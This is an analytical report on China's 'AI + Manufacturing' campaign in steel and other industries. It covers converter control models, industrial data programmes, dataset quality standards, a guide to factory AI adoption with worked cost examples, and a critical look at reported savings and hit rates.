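A steelmaking converter, for example, is a vessel in which a jet of oxygen burns carbon out of molten iron. The operator has to finish with the right carbon content and temperature, but can't easily measure either while the oxygen is blowing. The model's inputs are the weight, temperature and composition of the iron, the weight of the scrap, the oxygen flow and the make-up of the waste gas.

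The calculation starts with a balance of materials. Burning one kilogram of carbon to carbon monoxide takes about 0.93 cubic metres of oxygen. To bring 100 tonnes of iron from 4.3% carbon down to 0.05%, the converter must remove 4,250 kilograms of carbon, which takes about 4,000 cubic metres of oxygen. The real figure is higher because silicon burns too and some of the carbon becomes carbon dioxide, which takes twice as much oxygen. A second calculation, the heat balance, gives the final temperature.

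These balances leave out things like wet scrap, weighing errors and the age of the furnace lining. A learned model can estimate the error they cause:

predicted temperature = temperature from the heat balance + learned correction

Developers train the correction on past batches, using the difference between the measured and calculated temperatures. If the balance gives 1,670°C and similar batches ended 20 degrees cooler than calculated, the prediction is 1,650°C. The model only has to learn a small correction, so it needs fewer examples than one that predicts the temperature from data alone. Engineers can also cap the correction so that an unusual input can't push the prediction far from the calculated temperature.

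The last step is control. Shortly before the end, a probe measures the steel and the software recalculates. Suppose it predicts 1,684°C, which is 34 degrees too hot. Melting a tonne of cold scrap absorbs about 1.4 gigajoules, which cools 100 tonnes of steel by about 17 degrees, so the batch needs as much cooling as two tonnes of scrap would give. The software adds coolant, adjusts how much more oxygen to blow, and stops the jet. The final measurement becomes a training example for predicting later batches.

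### Industry models and their results

The state-owned steel group HBIS uses such a system at its Tangshan works. *给“河北造”插上AI翅膀②* (Liu, Yuan and Wu, 2026) describes how operators enter the type of steel they want and the system blows the oxygen, takes samples and adjusts the process, finishing a batch in half an hour. The system runs on HBIS's steel model, Weisaibo, and version 2.0 of the model combines large and small models. HBIS has raised its converter "hit rate" to 90% and cut the time it takes to develop high-grade car sheet from six months to three.

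A hit is a batch that ends within a set tolerance of its target. HBIS's 90% hit rate is hard to judge without knowing that tolerance or the hit rate before HBIS adopted the model. If temperature errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 9 degrees, the same model would have a hit rate of 90% with a tolerance of 15 degrees, 82% with 12 and 73% with 10. Steelmakers elsewhere have long reported rates around 90% using probes and conventional software. The result may be an improvement for HBIS, but it is weak evidence that a large model was necessary.

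The figures for the steelworks that uses AI to cut billets have a similar problem. The low cutting error is a clear result, but CCTV also credits the system with more than 200 million yuan (nearly $30 million) in benefits from cheaper ironmaking and lower fuel use. Ironmaking comes well before billet cutting, so the total probably includes savings from other systems.

| Model or system | Data | Size | Reported result |
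|---|---|---|---|
| Weisaibo 2.0 (HBIS) | Long-term production records from the steel group | Not given | 90% converter hit rate; car-sheet development in three months instead of six |
| Billet-cutting system | Five years of records and 2,000 items of workers' know-how | Not given | Error within 0.2% |
| Circuit-board inspection (Aqiu, a Suzhou company) | More than 5 million pictures | Not given | Rate of wrongly rejected boards down 90% |
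| Jishu, a model for tables of data | Checked on more than 800 datasets | 16 million parameters in an open version | Most of eight trial uses in Hebei tested by September 2026; no figures given |

CAICT and CRRC report the circuit-board result, which is the most useful for judging what data can do. Aqiu collected pictures of more than 100 kinds of defect, and its customers can measure the benefit by how many fewer boards they throw away or recheck.

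Hebei province has 65 industrial large models and 84 uses of large models, according to Liu, Yuan and Wu, or about 1.3 uses per model. Industry models are supposed to save money by giving many factories a common base, but most of Hebei's seem to have hardly been reused so far. The province's target for 2027 is four or five leading models, so officials probably don't expect all 65 to last.

CAICT's test centre in Baoding, Hebei, had evaluated 25 of the province's models by September, including some for medicine. It uses a benchmark called Fangsheng, which covers general abilities, performance in particular applications and industry knowledge. Qin Cuiya, who manages the centre's AI operations, says developers shouldn't rely on experience or expert meetings to decide whether a model is good enough. The plan calls for regular public rankings, which would let a factory compare models before paying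 for one.

### Can large models read sensor data?

Most factory data consists of numbers recorded over time, such as temperatures and vibrations, while language models learn mainly from text. Some researchers have tried to adapt language models to forecast such series. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024), Mingtian Tan and colleagues tested three of these systems by removing the language model or replacing it with a simple component. In most cases, the forecasts were as good or better. Their data included oil temperatures from Chinese power transformers. The language models in these systems are now old, but any supplier of an industrial model could repeat the test.

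Models trained on numerical data from the start have done better. Google's TimesFM, also from 2024, has 200 million parameters and was trained on about 100 billion data points. On time series outside its training data, it forecast nearly as well as models trained specifically for those series. But much of its training data came from web searches and Wikipedia page views, which behave very differently from furnace readings.

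Jishu, known in English as LimiX, is a Chinese model for tabular data. A user gives it rows of past batches with their results, plus a new row with the result missing, and it predicts that result without further training. This suits a factory with only a few hundred records. In a 2025 paper, its developers reported that it beat the decision-tree methods that many engineers use on such data. Hebei officials count it as a large model, although the open version has only 16 million parameters, less than 1/4,000 as many as a 70-billion-parameter language model. For models that work with sensor data, suitable training seems to matter much more than size.

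### Model-Data Resonance

In many companies one team builds datasets and another builds models, each with its own performance targets. The data team may spend a year collecting records that the model team can't use. Model-Data Resonance is meant to connect their work in a feedback loop.

Developers first list the data the model lacks. For the converter, they might count the past batches of each type of steel and find 20,000 of one and 40 of another. Engineers then turn raw records into a dataset by matching the clocks of different machines, converting units, removing readings from broken sensors and attaching the outcome to each batch. HBIS feeds data from its machine controllers straight into a central platform and installs extra equipment where machines can't connect.

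After training, developers trace the model's mistakes back to the data. Under rules from CAICT and CRRC, they check the labels if the model often gives wrong answers, add the situations it missed if it misses many real defects, and collect more varied examples if it fails on new cases.

The model can also help choose what people label next. If a defect detector gives a picture a 99% chance of showing a scratch, an inspector's label adds little, but at 50% it is valuable. Software can send inspectors only the doubtful pictures, which saves a great deal of labour. However, the detector may confidently pass an unfamiliar fault, so inspectors should also check some pictures at random.

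Representatives of Nanjing, Shenzhen and other pilot areas launched the programme in September 2025, three months before the eight bodies finished the plan. *New AI Model-data Resonance Initiative Launched* (Tang, 2026) reports that MIIT and the National Data Administration expanded it to 20 sectors, including steel, cars and aerospace, in May 2026. The two bodies aim to create a "virtuous interactive cycle" between models, data and applications by the end of 2026. That goal is too vague to test, but *推动“人工智能+制造”走深走实* (Huanqiu, 2026) reports that the programme's seven tasks have numerical indicators and staged assessments.

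Under the programme, developers are to train industry models on general datasets, which cover knowledge shared across a sector, and use specialist datasets, each made for a single use, to build small models or agents. Officials are also setting up "resonance spaces", where several companies can pool data and train models together. CAICT and CRRC recommend that a neutral third party run each regional space, with agreed rules for dividing earnings and assigning liability.

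Provinces spent much of 2026 organising. Shanxi, a coal and steel province, started its version in June and is forming consortia of data, model and computing companies (He, 2026, *“模数共振”行动启动 推动传统产业迭代*). Beijing published its plan on 3 July (Qianlong, 2026, *AI驱动产业创新*). MIIT was still outlining future work at a briefing on 20 October. It said it would apply the programme to production scheduling, process settings, defect detection and maintenance, and spread each industrial agent only once it had matured, CCTV News reported. HBIS has the most concrete results, but it had been collecting data for years before the programme began, so it is hard to tell from them how much the programme has added.

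### The industrial data programme

In March 2026, MIIT launched a second, overlapping data programme, the "industrial data foundation" programme (工业数据筑基行动), to deal with problems in collecting, pooling and using data. *工信部启动工业数据筑基行动* (China Electronics News, 2026) describes consortia led by large manufacturers, data platforms, industrial clusters, or cities that already run digital pilots for small firms. Each sector is to get a trusted platform for exchanging data and four libraries, one each for raw data, unsolved technical problems, standards and finished datasets.

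The platforms are also meant to run simulations and generate artificial examples of extreme conditions, to produce data that factories rarely record. Consortia can experiment with rules on who owns industrial data, what it is worth and how to share the income. At a meeting in Hangzhou on 22 October, MIIT officials again called for the programme to go ahead and for datasets that can circulate between companies, according to TMTPost (2026).

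In March, Jiangsu's industry department (2026) invited consortia of at least two organisations to apply for its own pilot, which runs until June 2027. Each consortium must build and register high-quality datasets, use them to improve models and offer them to other companies. Independent quality testing and open release of data are optional.

This may explain how Jiangsu alone can plan to match the national target of 100 datasets. Its 13 cities can each nominate up to 10 consortia, for a maximum of 130. Even if the province accepts only half, two registered datasets from each accepted consortium would be enough.

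### What makes a dataset "high-quality"

CAICT's quality tests cover completeness, accuracy, consistency, diversity, timeliness and legal compliance. Their meaning depends on the task. For a detector that looks for scratches on steel, good coverage means pictures of every grade, at every line speed, under clean and dirty lights. A million pictures from one quiet month would be less useful than a much smaller set from the whole year.

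Data must also be labelled carefully. Two inspectors may disagree about whether a mark is a scratch or harmless dirt, and the model is then trained on both labels. In process data, the difficulty is usually aligning records in time. A laboratory result at 10:40 may describe material that passed the sensors at 10:00, so matching it with the 10:40 sensor readings would train the model on a false connection.

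Examples of rare faults are the hardest data to collect. If one part in 10,000 has a certain defect, a factory must make about 5 million parts to see it 500 times. Rarity also makes accuracy misleading, because a detector that passes every part would be 99.99% accurate. In a batch of a million parts, a detector that catches 99% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of good parts would find 99 of the 100 faulty parts but also flag nearly 10,000 good ones. Inspectors who get about 100 false alarms for every real fault will soon stop checking them.

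Developers can add artificial examples, for instance by drawing realistic scratches on pictures of good steel. This works best for defects whose appearance people already know, and it can't supply a kind of fault that nobody has recorded. A detector that does well on artificial scratches may still miss real ones, so the final test needs real faults.

A dataset also needs a record of its origin, including the machine, the sensor and its last calibration. Without that record, engineers can't tell whether a jump in the recorded temperature came from the furnace or from a new thermometer. The owner has to decide who may use the data and for what. A dataset that only one company can open may be very useful to that company, but it doesn't help the rest of its sector.

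### How many of the 100 exist

MIIT doesn't appear to have published a count of the industrial datasets. On 27 November 2026, CCTV still described the 100 datasets as a goal for 2027 and gave no figure for progress.

The National Data Administration publishes figures covering all fields, from farming to science. By June 2026 China had more than 120,000 "high-quality" datasets totalling more than 1,565 petabytes, according to China Industry News, in *为AI“添燃料”* (2026). That is an average of about 13 terabytes per dataset. The administration's new national catalogue listed 1,433 datasets, and the administration had tested 12.

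| Basis for counting, all fields | Datasets by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Built and described as high-quality | More than 120,000 |
| Listed in the national catalogue | 1,433 |
| Tested by the National Data Administration's method | 12 |

Whether China meets the target of 100 industrial datasets depends far more on which datasets count than on how fast the work goes. If just 1% of the 120,000 datasets were industrial, China would have had 1,200, or 12 times the target. But if only datasets that passed the administration's test counted, it would have had far fewer than 100, even across all fields.

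Standards that would allow a stricter count of datasets are becoming available. The administration has overseen work on five national standards, including ones on how to build, format and classify datasets. MIIT has published its own standard for judging AI datasets, YD/T 6486-2025. CAICT's method, updated in December 2025, covers a dataset's documentation, the data itself and how well it works in a model. The administration also has testers inspect the data and then verify it with a baseline model. The model test is the most valuable part, because a tidy dataset can still lack the information a model needs.

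But the plan doesn't tie its target to any of these standards. MIIT could reach 100 by adding up datasets that consortia have registered, and Jiangsu's rules suggest that many of these will have no outside test. China will most likely announce well over 100 by the end of 2027. A list of the datasets with test results and terms of use would show how many another company could train on.

### Secrecy and changing plants

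Companies have good reasons not to share their data. A furnace's exact settings may be the result of decades of work, and a competitor could copy them from a detailed dataset. The firm that contributes the best data helps its rivals most, so it needs payment or something equally useful in return. One technical answer is federated learning, in which each plant trains the model on its own computers and sends back only changes to the parameters. The raw records stay at the plant, though the changes can still leak some information.

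Sharing data is difficult even inside one group. HBIS's plants in Tangshan, Handan and Shijiazhuang use different machines and software, and record the same process with different measurements, precision and frequency. Lai Bowen, who manages AI at the group's digital technology centre, says companies can buy computing power and train models but can't buy core data. If a single owner needs years to make its records match, a dataset for the whole steel industry will take longer. The most practical shared datasets may be narrow ones, such as pictures of surface defects, that reveal little about how a firm makes its steel.

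An accurate model can also become inaccurate when the plant changes. A new source of ore, a repaired lining or a replaced sensor can alter the relation between inputs and results, which engineers call drift. The model keeps making confident predictions from old patterns. Engineers can detect drift by comparing each prediction with the later measurement and raising an alarm when the errors grow. In the converter example, they could then switch off the learned correction, rely on the heat balance alone and retrain on new batches.

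CAICT and CRRC expect the loop between models and data to become largely automatic, with systems that keep improving themselves. But once a model controls a process, it tends to use similar settings every time. The plant then produces thousands of nearly identical records that show little about what would happen at other settings. Adding these records may make the model more certain without making it better. For the model to keep improving, engineers have to vary the settings on purpose within safe limits and accept that some batches will be slightly worse.

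## Introducing AI in a factory, step by step

The plan's second appendix is a guide for manufacturers on adopting AI. Most of its 29 points are general advice, but together they make a usable procedure: assess the factory, choose the uses, upgrade machines and software, prepare data, obtain computing power, choose and adapt a model, try it in production, deploy it and review the results. MIIT puts the detailed choice of uses after the points on data and computing. A firm should make that choice earlier, because it can't know which sensors or servers to buy until it knows what they are for.

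### Assessing the factory

The procedure starts with assessing the factory against national standards. One of them, GB/T 39116-2020, grades digital maturity on five levels. At level 1 the factory has begun to plan. At level 2 it has automated its core equipment and keeps digital records of separate activities, such as purchasing or machining. At level 3 these systems exchange data. At level 4 the factory uses data and models to predict and optimise. At level 5 it keeps improving the models and coordinates with suppliers and customers.

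A factory's level determines which AI projects are realistic. A camera that detects scratches can work in a level 2 factory. A scheduling system needs live data on orders, inventory and machines at once, which usually means level 3.

Few Chinese factories have had to prove they are at level 3. The government awards smart-factory titles in four tiers, and *智能工厂梯度培育要素条件* (2025), the official conditions, requires level 2 for the lower two tiers, level 3 for the third and level 4 for the top. CAICT's *智能工厂发展报告* (2026) counts more than 35,000 factories in the basic tier, 8,000 in the second, 500 in the third and 15 at the top. Only about 1% of the factories with a title had to reach level 3, and small firms can't apply for one. Some factories in the lower tiers may be above the level their title requires.

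The diagnosis should also include an economic analysis and a risk assessment, and it may show that a firm isn't ready for AI. When MIIT published an earlier guide on digital transformation, a ministry official said that most manufacturers no longer resisted the idea but didn't know what they needed or how to proceed, and that many available products were immature.

### Office first, production later

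MIIT advises firms to begin with business management and product design, and to phase in testing and production afterwards. It doesn't explain this order, but the order makes sense because office and design work already consists of text, tables and drawings, which general-purpose models can handle without new sensors. Mistakes also do less damage there, since an employee can correct a bad draft before sending it to a customer, while a wrong oxygen setting can spoil 100 tonnes of steel. Firms can also install a writing assistant without stopping a production line.

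The earlier guide, which MIIT issued with two other bodies, took a similar approach to generative AI. According to Laoyaoba, a Chinese technology news site, the guide encouraged firms to use it first in customer management and after-sales service, to reduce costs there.

Steelmakers have mostly done the opposite. Wang (2026) reports in *唐山17个钢铁领域垂直大模型落地应用* that steel firms in Tangshan use 17 specialised large models, and nearly all the article's examples are in production or logistics. Reports on three other steelmakers also focus on production (China Daily, 2025; Nanjing Daily, *大模型“进”高炉，老行当“炼”出新精彩*, 2026; Wallstreetcn, *工厂一线，大模型开始接老师傅的班了*).

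| Company | Use | Reported saving | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shougang, Qian'an works | Routing of molten iron | 70 million yuan a year | Wang |
| Shougang Jingtang | Logistics | About 12 million yuan a year | Wang |
| Zongheng Steel | Grading scrap by camera | About 10 million yuan a year | Wang |
| Baochun, an online trading company | Price forecasts for purchasing and sales | More than 100 million yuan a year for its steel customers | Wang |
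| Nanjing Steel | Mixing ores for the blast furnace | More than 300 million yuan a year | Nanjing Daily |
| Yongyang Special Steel | Converter control | More than 20 yuan per tonne of steel | Wallstreetcn |
| Xinxing Ductile Iron Pipes | Mixing coals for coke | 9.4 yuan per tonne of coke | China Daily |

The companies or local officials reported all these savings. The coal figure is among the more believable because Nanjing Steel reports a similar saving of 5 to 10 yuan per tonne of coke.

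Steelmakers have reason to start with production because they spend most of their money there. Huawei, which sells AI to the industry, puts the blast furnace at about 70% of production costs at Baowu, the world's largest steelmaker. Steelworks also had thousands of sensors before large models existed. MIIT's sequence better suits a furniture maker with few sensors and a lot of paperwork. Even in Tangshan, the largest saving in the table comes from price forecasting, a management use, although that figure is a total for several firms.

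The national picture is similar. China Policy finds that the official list of model cases favours single uses such as visual inspection over projects that connect several processes. CCTV reports that AI was mainly a production tool until this year and is only now spreading into design and management. Leading firms are thus following the guide's sequence in reverse. But officials and journalists chose which firms to write about, and they rarely cover simple office uses such as a clerk sorting invoices with a chatbot.

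A firm can follow both the guide and the smart-factory scheme, although even the scheme's lowest tier requires digital equipment in production. It would first connect its machines and collect reliable data, use AI in the office meanwhile, and add AI to production when the data is good enough.

### Choosing uses and indicators

A firm can look for ideas in *智能制造典型场景参考指引* (2025), an official list of 40 typical smart-manufacturing scenarios. The guide narrows the choice to five areas and gives indicators for each. The firm should choose its indicators before it chooses a model, so it can compare candidate models on the same measures.

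| Area | Uses to emphasise | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Research and design | Design assistance, quick generation of drawings | Design revisions per unit of time, number of proposals, share of proposals adopted |
| Pilot testing | Simulation models, automatic generation of test data | Efficiency of simulation and modelling, share of test items covered |
| Production | Scheduling, visual inspection | Overall efficiency, pass rate, missed warnings, false alarms |
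| Marketing and service | Personalised recommendations, after-sales support | Conversion rate (the share of contacts that lead to a sale), response time |
| Maintenance and management | Predicting equipment failures, saving energy, supporting decisions | Accuracy of failure predictions, reduction in maintenance costs |

Some indicators are much easier to inflate than others. A design model can produce 1,000 proposals in an afternoon, so the share that engineers adopt is more informative than the number produced. Maintenance costs can fall for a year because the firm postponed repairs, so the firm should also track breakdowns.

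MIIT sets no target values, so each firm needs its own baseline from before the change. Yongyang's report gives a more useful baseline than most. The company trained its converter model on records of 200,000 batches and raised the share of batches that met the carbon target from 75% to 97%. Nanjing Steel's baseline is less clear. Nanjing Daily reported in June 2026 that the share of top-grade iron had risen from 80% to 99%, a gain of 19 percentage points. Six weeks later, Xinhua's *AI助力炼钢提“智”增“绿”* (2026) put the gain at "ten-odd" points. That could just cover 19, but the two reports may also use different starting dates.

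### Machines, software and data

Many factories still have what the guide calls "dumb" equipment, machines that run well but produce no digital data. They also have "dumb" jobs, where the worker records nothing a computer can read. Factories can address both by adding sensors, smart meters, networks and small computers near the machines. They may also need to replace older control software, including the manufacturing execution system, which tracks orders through the workshop, and the distributed control system, which runs valves and motors in a process plant.

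Delong Steel in Hebei needed cameras before it could inspect its steel strip. The strip leaves the line too fast to check by eye, so the company couldn't trace customers' complaints to a cause and often paid compensation instead. Xie (2026), in *AI当“质检员”，带钢告别“摸黑生产”*, describes six high-speed cameras that photograph both sides of the strip at three frames a second. They take about 1,200 pictures of each coil, so a coil passes in a little over a minute.

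People had to label the pictures before using them for training. Delong's team spent three months marking the type and severity of defects in 200,000 pictures, covering 23 kinds of defect. Dataset standards can help a firm decide when its labelling is good enough, but they don't reduce the time labelling takes.

Some of the necessary data exists only in people's heads. MIIT recommends an "experience library" of past failures and operating techniques, alongside libraries of physical principles and simulation models. At Shougang's cold-rolling company in Beijing, each planner could schedule at most 100 coils a day by hand, using rules that nobody had written down. Engineers had to learn these rules from the planners before they could build a scheduling system, according to Huanqiu's *首钢冷轧探索传统产业转型升级*. The company's whole digital transformation took four years.

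Nanjing Steel began organising its data years before it released a large model. Its central store now holds more than 95% of its core data, from over a million collection points, and the company has built more than 300 AI models using that data. This example supports doing the data work early, but a smaller firm can't afford to digitise everything first. It can start with the data for one use, as Delong did, and choose formats that later projects can share.

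### Cloud or own servers

MIIT encourages most firms to rent computing power from a cloud provider and to expand in stages. Renting takes little money up front, and the firm can stop if the project fails. MIIT considers in-house servers suitable for firms with good digital foundations and strict data security requirements. These servers also keep working when the internet connection fails, but the firm must maintain them and pay for them even when they are idle.

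Whether buying servers is cheaper than renting them in the cloud usually depends on how much the firm will use them. Suppose a server costs 900,000 yuan, lasts three years and takes another 100,000 yuan a year to run, for a total of 400,000 yuan a year. If an equivalent cloud machine costs 100 yuan an hour, buying is cheaper once the firm uses it for more than 4,000 hours a year, or about 11 hours a day. At these prices, a firm that runs inspection on a production line day and night would save money by buying, but renting would be cheaper for a firm that trains a model for three weeks a year.

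The guide recommends that firms train and compress models in the cloud, then run the small finished models next to the machines.

An all-in-one machine, a server that comes with a model already installed, is a third option. CAICT's *大模型一体机应用研究报告* (2025) lists fast installation, control over data and ease of use as advantages. But the buyer depends on one supplier for both hardware and software, and the model may be outdated long before the server wears out. Before buying, a firm should check that it can replace the model on its own.

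### A mature product or a new one

MIIT advises firms to prefer mature products already proven in their industry. A buyer can visit a factory that uses the product, ask what went wrong, and share the cost of development with other customers. Developing a new system takes longer. Delong says it spent 18 months developing its inspection model, although Xie's dates don't quite match that, since the company approved the project in 2024 and started using the model in early 2025.

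A factory has the strongest case for a new system when its materials or machines are unusual. Baotou Steel in Inner Mongolia uses ore from the Bayan Obo mine, and general products on the market often cannot handle the ore's complex composition, according to Baotou News's *在包头，AI可以炼钢了！你敢信？* (2026). Baotou Steel's software company in Beijing designed the algorithms, and staff in Baotou adapted them to the process. Experienced steelworkers labelled pictures of the converter's flame frame by frame.

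Baotou Steel reports that more than 92% of batches now meet both the carbon and the temperature targets, and that production costs are down 1.5% and carbon emissions are down 8% per tonne of steel. The emissions figure can't refer to the whole steelworks, because a converter control system has little influence on the blast furnaces, which produce most of the emissions. Baotou Steel also doesn't say how a bought system performed on the same converter, so its results don't prove that it needed its own system.

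A firm can find out fairly cheaply whether a mature product will work by giving the supplier a few thousand of its own past cases without the results. If the product predicts the results well enough, the firm has no reason to develop another. If it doesn't, the supplier may still be able to adapt it.

### Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning

Adapting a language model can take anything from a few hours to several months. MIIT recommends trying the cheap methods first.

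Prompting means writing better instructions for the model, often with a few examples of good answers, without changing the model's parameters. The guide suggests a library of tested prompts for routine problems and unusual cases, so that each employee doesn't have to start from scratch.

Retrieval gives the model information it never saw in training. Suppose a mechanic asks what an error code on a compressor means. Software has already divided the company's manuals and repair records into short passages, and it adds the ones closest to the question to the prompt. The model uses them to write an answer and can cite the page. When the manufacturer revises the manual, the firm replaces the document without retraining the model. Retrieval fails when the search returns the wrong passage, and it can't give the model a skill that no document describes, such as recognising a worn bearing from its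 vibration.

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the firm's own examples and changes its parameters. It works well for teaching the model a consistent format, a specialised vocabulary or a new kind of input. But it needs good examples, it can weaken abilities the model had before, and the firm has to repeat it whenever it moves to a newer model. It is a poor way to store facts that change every month. For these reasons, a firm should try prompting and retrieval first, and can stop there if the answers are adequate.

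Developers who fine-tune can change all of a model's parameters or only a small part of them. With a common training method, full fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer must store corrections and running averages as well as the parameters. Full fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 112 gigabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes to run it.

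The best-known partial method, low-rank adaptation, keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to each table of them:

new table = original table + B × A

An original table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Training the 7-billion-parameter model this way takes roughly 15 gigabytes plus working memory, which fits on one fairly ordinary accelerator. The firm can also keep a separate small addition for each task. Full fine-tuning can learn larger changes, and may be worth its cost when the firm has a lot of data that looks nothing like what the model was trained on.

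MIIT makes an exception for production scheduling, where it recommends full fine-tuning of forecasting models on the line's past data. This takes little memory because such models are small. Google's TimesFM, with 200 million parameters, would need only about 3 gigabytes. For inspection, the guide recommends fine-tuning a pretrained model on a small set of labelled defects, and for fault diagnosis it adds sound and other sensor data. The advice to start with prompting therefore applies mostly to office work. A firm that wants to inspect strip or predict failures usually has to start by training a model.

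### The trial

A model that does well on past data may fail on the production line, where lighting changes and sensors get dirty. The guide therefore requires a trial in real production conditions before deployment. The safest version is a silent trial, in which the model receives live data and makes predictions while workers continue as before. Engineers then compare its predictions with what happened.

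Chinese firms rarely publicise abandoned AI projects, but Shandong Haihua, a chemical company, has described one that failed at first. The company depends on a chlorine compressor that runs day and night in corrosive conditions and has no spare. Mechanics used to hold a listening rod against it and judge faults by ear. In February 2025, Haihua began working with the software company Inspur on an agent to predict failures. Wallstreetcn reports that the agent was only 60% to 70% accurate when they first deployed it at the end of May.

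At that level it couldn't have been trusted to stop the machine. An unplanned stop costs Haihua more than 30,000 yuan an hour and lasts at least eight hours, so each one costs at least 240,000 yuan. Three needless stops would cost nearly as much as the 800,000 yuan the company spent on maintenance in a year. The engineers repeatedly consulted experienced mechanics to turn what the mechanics heard and saw into measurable quantities, and accuracy eventually passed 95%. The report doesn't define accuracy, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors are missed faults and how many are false alarms. The first version failed because it lacked the mechanics' knowledge, which a larger model wouldn't have supplied.

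Firms also have to decide where to hold the trial. An MIIT official recommends going from easy to hard, but Baotou Steel chose an ageing converter with its most complicated raw materials because the team wanted to tackle the hardest case first. Starting with an easy case is better when a firm is unsure whether the technology works at all, because if a trial on the hardest machine failed, the firm would not know why. Starting with the hardest case makes more sense once the basic method has worked at other steelworks, as converter models have.

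Many projects stop at or before this stage. TMTPost's *钢铁上市公司AI透视*, a review of listed steel companies, concludes that more of the industry's AI appears in company reports than on production lines.

### When an inspection system pays

In this invented example, a factory makes 10,000 parts a day, of which 50 (0.5%) are defective. An inspection system misses 2% of the defective parts and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

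The system catches 49 of the 50 defective parts, but it also flags about 100 of the 9,950 good ones, so two alarms in three are wrong. Workers have to recheck about 149 parts a day, which is much less work than checking all 10,000.

Whether the system pays depends on what a missed defect costs. Suppose that each recheck costs 5 yuan and always gives the right answer, and that the equipment costs 1,500 yuan a day including upkeep. The factory then spends 745 yuan a day on rechecks and 2,245 yuan in total. If it had no inspection before, the system prevents 49 defective parts from reaching customers:

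daily saving = 49 × cost of a missed defect − 2,245 yuan

This is positive if a missed defect costs more than about 46 yuan.

Most factories already have inspectors, though. Suppose they cost 1,200 yuan a day and catch 45 of the 50 defective parts. The system then saves their wages but prevents only four more misses:

daily saving = 1,200 yuan + 4 × cost of a missed defect − 2,245 yuan

Now a missed defect has to cost more than about 261 yuan before the system pays.

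| Cost of one missed defect | Daily saving compared with no inspection | Daily saving compared with existing inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 yuan | −1,265 yuan | −965 yuan |
| 100 yuan | 2,655 yuan | −645 yuan |
| 1,000 yuan | 46,755 yuan | 2,955 yuan |

A maker of brake parts should buy the AI inspection system, but a maker of plastic clips should probably keep its human inspectors or go without inspection. Suppliers often calculate the system's savings against having no inspection, which gives much larger figures than a comparison with human inspectors.

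The factory can also adjust the detector, which gives each part a score and raises an alarm above a threshold that engineers choose. Suppose a higher threshold doubles the misses to two a day but cuts false alarms from 1% of good parts to 0.2%. Workers then recheck only about 68 parts a day, which saves about 405 yuan. The change is worth making if a missed defect costs less than that. The best threshold therefore depends on the product, and the factory has to compare the guide's two indicators, missed warnings and false alarms, by how much they cost.

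Improvements elsewhere in the factory can make the alarms less useful. If better machining cuts the share of defective parts from 0.5% to 0.1%, the same system catches about 10 defective parts a day but still raises 100 false alarms, so about nine in ten alarms are wrong.

Nanjing Steel has published comparable results from real production. It looks for cracks by magnetising steel and applying iron powder, which gathers at breaks in the surface. Its AI system recognises 98.5% of defects with a false-alarm rate below 2%, and has cut inspection time by more than half. If the 2% is a share of good parts, the system would raise up to 199 false alarms a day in the example above, four times the number of real ones. If it is a share of alarms, at most one alarm in 50 would be false. A buyer needs to ask which the supplier means. The same applies to Delong's 90% accuracy, which could refer to defects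 found, defects correctly named, or something else.

### Deployment and review

After a successful trial, engineers connect the model to the factory's other software and give workers a way to use it. At Delong, a screen lists the defects on each coil, and workers can click on a defect to see its picture, position and size. The company stores the results so it can look up a coil if a customer complains. Nanjing Steel's workers can ask for an analysis by speaking into their office messaging app.

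The firm must also decide how much the model may do by itself. The model can display a warning, propose a setting for a worker to approve, or change the setting directly. Nanjing Steel's control room uses the first approach for its converters. The system raises an alarm and guides the people who step in. Workers can override a bad suggestion, but waiting for them slows the system down. Direct control makes sense only when a quick response matters and ordinary control software keeps the machine within safe limits. The firm should also test security before the model has access to equipment.

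In the guide's last step, a dedicated team regularly reviews each model's accuracy, speed, use of computing power, cost, security and stability. These reviews matter most for models that control a process, because they are prone to drift. *AI + Precision Control*, from the University of Science and Technology Beijing, notes that traditional control models in metallurgy also lose accuracy in operation and don't adjust when engineers change the process. The team should therefore be able to withdraw a model as well as improve it, and should compare the model's benefits with the indicators the firm chose at the start.

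### The steel-billet case

The best-known success of the "AI + Manufacturing" campaign is a steelworks system that cuts billets with an error of no more than 0.2%. *安徽工业大学：为钢铁生产线装上“智慧大脑”* (2026), an earlier Guangming Daily report, shows that CCTV's account of the system describes several systems as one. CCTV says that engineers trained it on five years of production records and 2,000 items of workers' know-how, and that it has brought the company more than 200 million yuan.

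The newspaper reports that the billet cutter is at Anhui Changjiang Steel, part of Baowu. A team from Anhui University of Technology developed it, and CCTV interviewed a vice-dean from the same university. In a continuous caster, liquid steel solidifies into a long bar, and a torch cuts the moving bar into billets. A rolling mill then turns each billet into products of fixed length. If a billet is too light, the last product comes out short, and if it is too heavy, some steel is left over, so either way some steel is scrapped.

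Cutting every billet to the same length doesn't give the same weight, because the bar's thickness varies slightly with temperature, casting speed and wear. A billet 12 metres long and 15 centimetres square weighs about 2,120 kilograms. If the scale shows 2,130, the simplest correction is:

next length = 12 metres × 2,120 ÷ 2,130 = 11.94 metres

The torch cuts the next billet about 6 centimetres shorter. A learned model can improve on this rule by anticipating changes, such as a rise in casting speed. An error of 0.2% on this two-tonne billet is about 4 kilograms, or 24 millimetres of length. That is a good result, although both reports are clearly wrong to compare the error to the width of a hair.

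According to Guangming Daily, the team also combined the records and know-how used for cutting with metallurgical theory to make a knowledge base for the whole process, from raw materials to rolling. It built a large model and a set of agents on this knowledge base. More than 10 of its specialised models now run on 50 production lines at over 20 companies. Some set the ore mix, some estimate conditions inside the blast furnace, and others control converters and rolling.

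The financial benefit also comes from the whole set. The newspaper puts the total at more than 500 million yuan across all the companies. It lists cuts of 3% to 5% in the cost of raw materials for ironmaking and 1% to 2% in fuel, and more than 8 million yuan a year in avoided losses from liquid steel leaks during casting. The 200 million yuan that CCTV reports also comes from cheaper ironmaking and lower fuel use, which a billet cutter can't affect.

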